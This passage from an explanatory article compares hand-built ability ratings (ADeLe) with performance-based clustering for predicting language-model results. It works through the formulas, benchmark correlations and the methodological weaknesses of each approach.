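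Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Each predictor used the 19 numbers to estimate whether its model would answer a question correctly. The researchers compared these predictors with one that used averaged word vectors (a basic kind of embedding) and with a Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The scores below are the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

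| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Averaged word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings held up best on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a predictor can't rely on quirks of sources it has already seen. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

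However, much of this predictive power doesn't come from skills. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that atypicality, volume and guessability alone gave 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. The other 16 scales alone gave 0.827 and 0.731. The two sets carry much of the same information, probably because both reflect how hard a question is. On new benchmarks, six of the 19 scales did almost as well as all of them (0.742 against 0.747). These results are a good reason to rate questions with written rubrics, but only weak evidence that the scales measure 18 separate abilities.

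Comparing models gives better evidence that at least some of the scales measure different things. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training models to reason step by step improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, even in models with 7 billion parameters.

The supplement also compares ADeLe with two other hand-built taxonomies, using a formula that needs no training once the abilities are known. For each scale, the formula turns the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, so an ability of 4.3 and a demand of 3 give 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.3), or 79%. It then takes a kind of average over the scales. At its best, the formula scored 0.757 with ADeLe's scales. It scored 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from knowledge up to evaluation, and 0.671 with a list of six kinds of task, such as summarizing, so the choice of hand-built categories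 makes some difference.

### Can test scores decide the categories?

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than language models, because the structure of human abilities changes very slowly. Suppose no model in a sample can add three-digit numbers. Addition explains none of the differences between the models, so no factor for it appears. A year later some models can do it, and a factor may appear. A year after that they all can, and the factor disappears, although addition is as much a skill as before. The team also points out that psychologists spent decades assembling a varied enough set of tests, and that nobody has done the same for language models.

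These are strong objections, and they fit the conflicting results of one, three and eight factors. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both the ADeLe paper and the study that found three. The ADeLe team also claims that it is inconsistent to believe in one to three abilities while calling models' abilities uneven. This is less convincing, because Ilić and Gignac's general factor explained 66% of the variance, which leaves plenty of room for a model to be good at one test and bad at another.

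Fixed scales also run into problems as models change. ADeLe has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models it tested already had some abilities above 5. Those ability estimates depend partly on the shape of the curve and on an assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. Current models are much stronger than o1, so measuring them well would require harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels from 5 to "10 or above" and keep old scores comparable with new ones.

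### Why mathematics tests agree with coding tests

The headings on leaderboards are much cruder than ADeLe's scales. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models that had taken both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One sentence in Epoch AI's notes gives these figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

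Squaring the correlations gives a rough idea of how much the categories help predict a model's rank. Its rank on one test typically accounts for about 62% of the variation in ranks on another test in the same category, and about 46% on a test in a different category. A buyer could therefore get most of the information that a mathematics score gives about other mathematics tests from a coding score.

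Even this small gap is uncertain. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, a drop nearly as large as the gap. Taking a median over many pairs removes some of this noise, but many of the pairs share the same models, so the pairs are not independent.

The gap could also make the headings look less useful than they are. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises both correlations. Suppose a model's overall strength correlates at 0.8 with every benchmark. The formula used earlier to hold model size constant then gives these correlations among equally strong models:

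$$\frac{0.79 - 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.68 - 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.11$$

In that case, the headings would distinguish well between models of similar strength. If overall strength correlated at only 0.7 with each benchmark, the figures would be 0.59 and 0.37, and the headings would matter less. We can't tell from the published medians which case is closer to the truth. The medians show that the usual headings add little when the models span several years, but someone choosing between this month's best models needs a comparison of recent models only.

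The gap may also be small because benchmarks often don't test what their headings suggest. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions demand, and found no overlap for nine of them. Some failed because they also required many other abilities, and others because their questions covered too narrow a range of difficulty. Two benchmarks with different headings may therefore test much the same mixture of abilities, which would be a fault in their labels and not necessarily in the idea of separate skills.

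### Text clusters adjusted by results

Wu and colleagues tested subject headings more directly. Their method, evidence-calibrated clustering, starts from the embeddings of questions and adjusts the groups according to which models gave better answers. Each cluster has a centre, as in K-means, and also its own ranking of the models. The ranking is a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model a strength θ and estimates the chance that model *j* beats model *i* as

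$$P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \theta_i)}}$$

If model A's strength is 1.5 higher than model B's in one cluster, A should win 82% of their comparisons there. If A's strength is 0.5 lower than B's in another cluster, A should win 38% there.

A question can belong partly to several clusters. For question *q* and cluster *k*, the program calculates a loss, which is lower when the cluster suits the question better:

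$$\ell(q,k) = \ell_{\text{comp}}(q,k) - \lambda\, x_q \cdot c_k$$

The first term measures how badly the cluster's ranking predicts the comparisons on that question. In the second, $x_q \cdot c_k$ measures how close the question's embedding is to the cluster's centre, and λ sets how much the wording counts. The question's weight in the cluster is

$$r_{qk} = \frac{e^{-\ell(q,k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell(q,j)/T}}$$

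With *T* at 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues use, a question whose loss is 0.1 lower in the first of two clusters gets a weight of 73% for that cluster and 27% for the other. In the example, A's overall chance of winning on that question is then 0.73 × 82% + 0.27 × 38%, or about 70%. The program starts with random weights. It then alternates between updating the centres and rankings to fit the weights and updating the weights to fit the centres and rankings, until they settle.

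To test the clusters, Wu and colleagues predicted comparisons on new questions and measured how much each grouping reduced the error compared with a single ranking of the models for all questions. On three benchmarks with subject labels, their method beat the human labels by an average of 17.64 percentage points on this measure. It beat clusters based only on wording by 17.99 points on the same benchmarks and by 18.02 points on three broader collections.

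Plain text clusters therefore did no better than human labels. Human labels did little better than a single ranking, and they did worse on MMLU, which has 57 subjects. The large gains came only with data about how the models had performed.

Most of the gain, however, depends on giving the method the result of one comparison between two models *on the new question* before it makes predictions for that question. Predictions based on the human labels don't use such a result. Without that result, the method's lead over text clusters on the broader collections falls from 18.02 points to about 1.

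This extra comparison can reveal some of the other outcomes the method is scored on. If answers are either right or wrong, any comparison that isn't a tie shows that one model was right and the other wrong. Suppose 8 of 13 models answered a question correctly. That makes 40 pairs without a tie, and the method is given the result for one. Of the other 39 pairs, 11 include one of those two models, so their outcomes are already settled, since a model that was right can't lose to one that was wrong. The method doesn't work out these outcomes explicitly, but it gives more weight to clusters that fit the result it was given. Scoring only the pairs that include neither model would be a fairer test.

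The text clusters had the same extra comparison but gained much less from it, so the adjusted clusters seem to capture which results go together. But one can apply a subject heading before running any model, and for that use the relevant improvement is about 1 point. It appeared in all three collections, which is encouraging, but it is small.

### Two wins over weak opponents

Neither approach has yet beaten the best version of the other. ADeLe's hand-built ratings beat averaged word vectors, and Wu and colleagues' discovered clusters beat subject headings, but neither result compares a discovered skill map with rated demands.

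The two studies also predicted different things. ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, which depends heavily on how hard the question is. Wu and colleagues predict which of two models will answer the same question better, where much of the effect of difficulty cancels out. Ratings that captured only difficulty could do well at the first task and badly at the second. A fair comparison would test both approaches on both tasks, using the same models and questions. A simple version would replace the text embeddings in Wu and colleagues' program with ADeLe's ratings.

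For now, the choice depends on what someone needs:

| | Hand-built categories | Discovered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Rated demands carry over to new benchmarks, but subject headings say little about which model will win | Performance data help most when there is already a result for the new question |
| Coverage | Can include untested skills, but not ones nobody thought of | Can include unexpected groups, but only from the available questions |
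| Stability as models change | Definitions last, but tests become too easy | New models or data can change the groups |
| Legibility | People define each category before seeing results | Names usually come afterwards and may not fit |
| Cost | Mostly expert work and rating at the start | New results, often from several models |

Researchers can keep discovered categories stable by fixing the set and sorting new questions into it, as Zeng and colleagues did with their tree. The fixed set then works like a hand-built list, and it too may become outdated if new models differ from one another in ways the old ones did not.

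The costs are also closer than they look. GPT-4o made nearly 290,000 ratings for ADeLe, but only had to do this once, and a sample of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability profiles as all 16,108. Wu and colleagues' program runs on an ordinary processor and works well with about three comparisons per question. But to choose a model for a request at full strength, it first needs two models to answer the request and a judge to compare their answers. For a short request, that could cost more than sending it straight to the best model.

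### How human are the discovered categories?

A defender of hand-built taxonomies might object that discovery also relies on human categories. People choose the benchmarks, and both the embedding model and the language model that names the groups learn from human writing. Having a model write the tests doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting categories then depend on which model wrote them.

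In the naming step, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two sets of questions at a time and prompted it to list one to three "hidden capabilities" for each. The prompt defined these as skills beyond the surface topic and included examples, such as solving problems with several constraints. According to GPT-5.2's summaries, one set of chemistry questions required drawing conclusions from evidence such as spectroscopy, and another required designing under constraints, such as a drug that attacks only certain bacteria. People checked the summaries, and the distinction may be real. Giving GPT-5.2 two random halves of the chemistry questions would show whether it produces equally convincing differences where there are none.

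The objection applies less to the groups themselves. If discovery only reproduced familiar subjects, groups based on results would look much like groups based on wording, but in Wu and colleagues' data the two hardly overlapped. However, the groups still depend on the choice of questions. ADeLe's collection had only about 300 questions suitable for measuring how well a model understands other minds, so a clustering method would have little chance of finding several distinct social skills in it. Zhou and colleagues accept that hand-built categories also have limits, writing that "all taxonomies are culture-laden".

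Combining the approaches, as *TIDE* does, can reduce some of these problems. The ADeLe Team similarly suggests that the initial taxonomy matters little if researchers then keep the dimensions that predict best for a particular model and set of tasks. But that selection may not transfer to other models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful of the 19 numbers for predicting the Llama models' results, but it wasn't among the top ten for the small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

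A more cautious combination would use fixed definitions to compare models over time, and clustering within each defined category to look for weaknesses the definitions miss. Researchers could define each new group, write fresh questions from that definition, and add the definition to the list if models show the same strengths and weaknesses on those questions.
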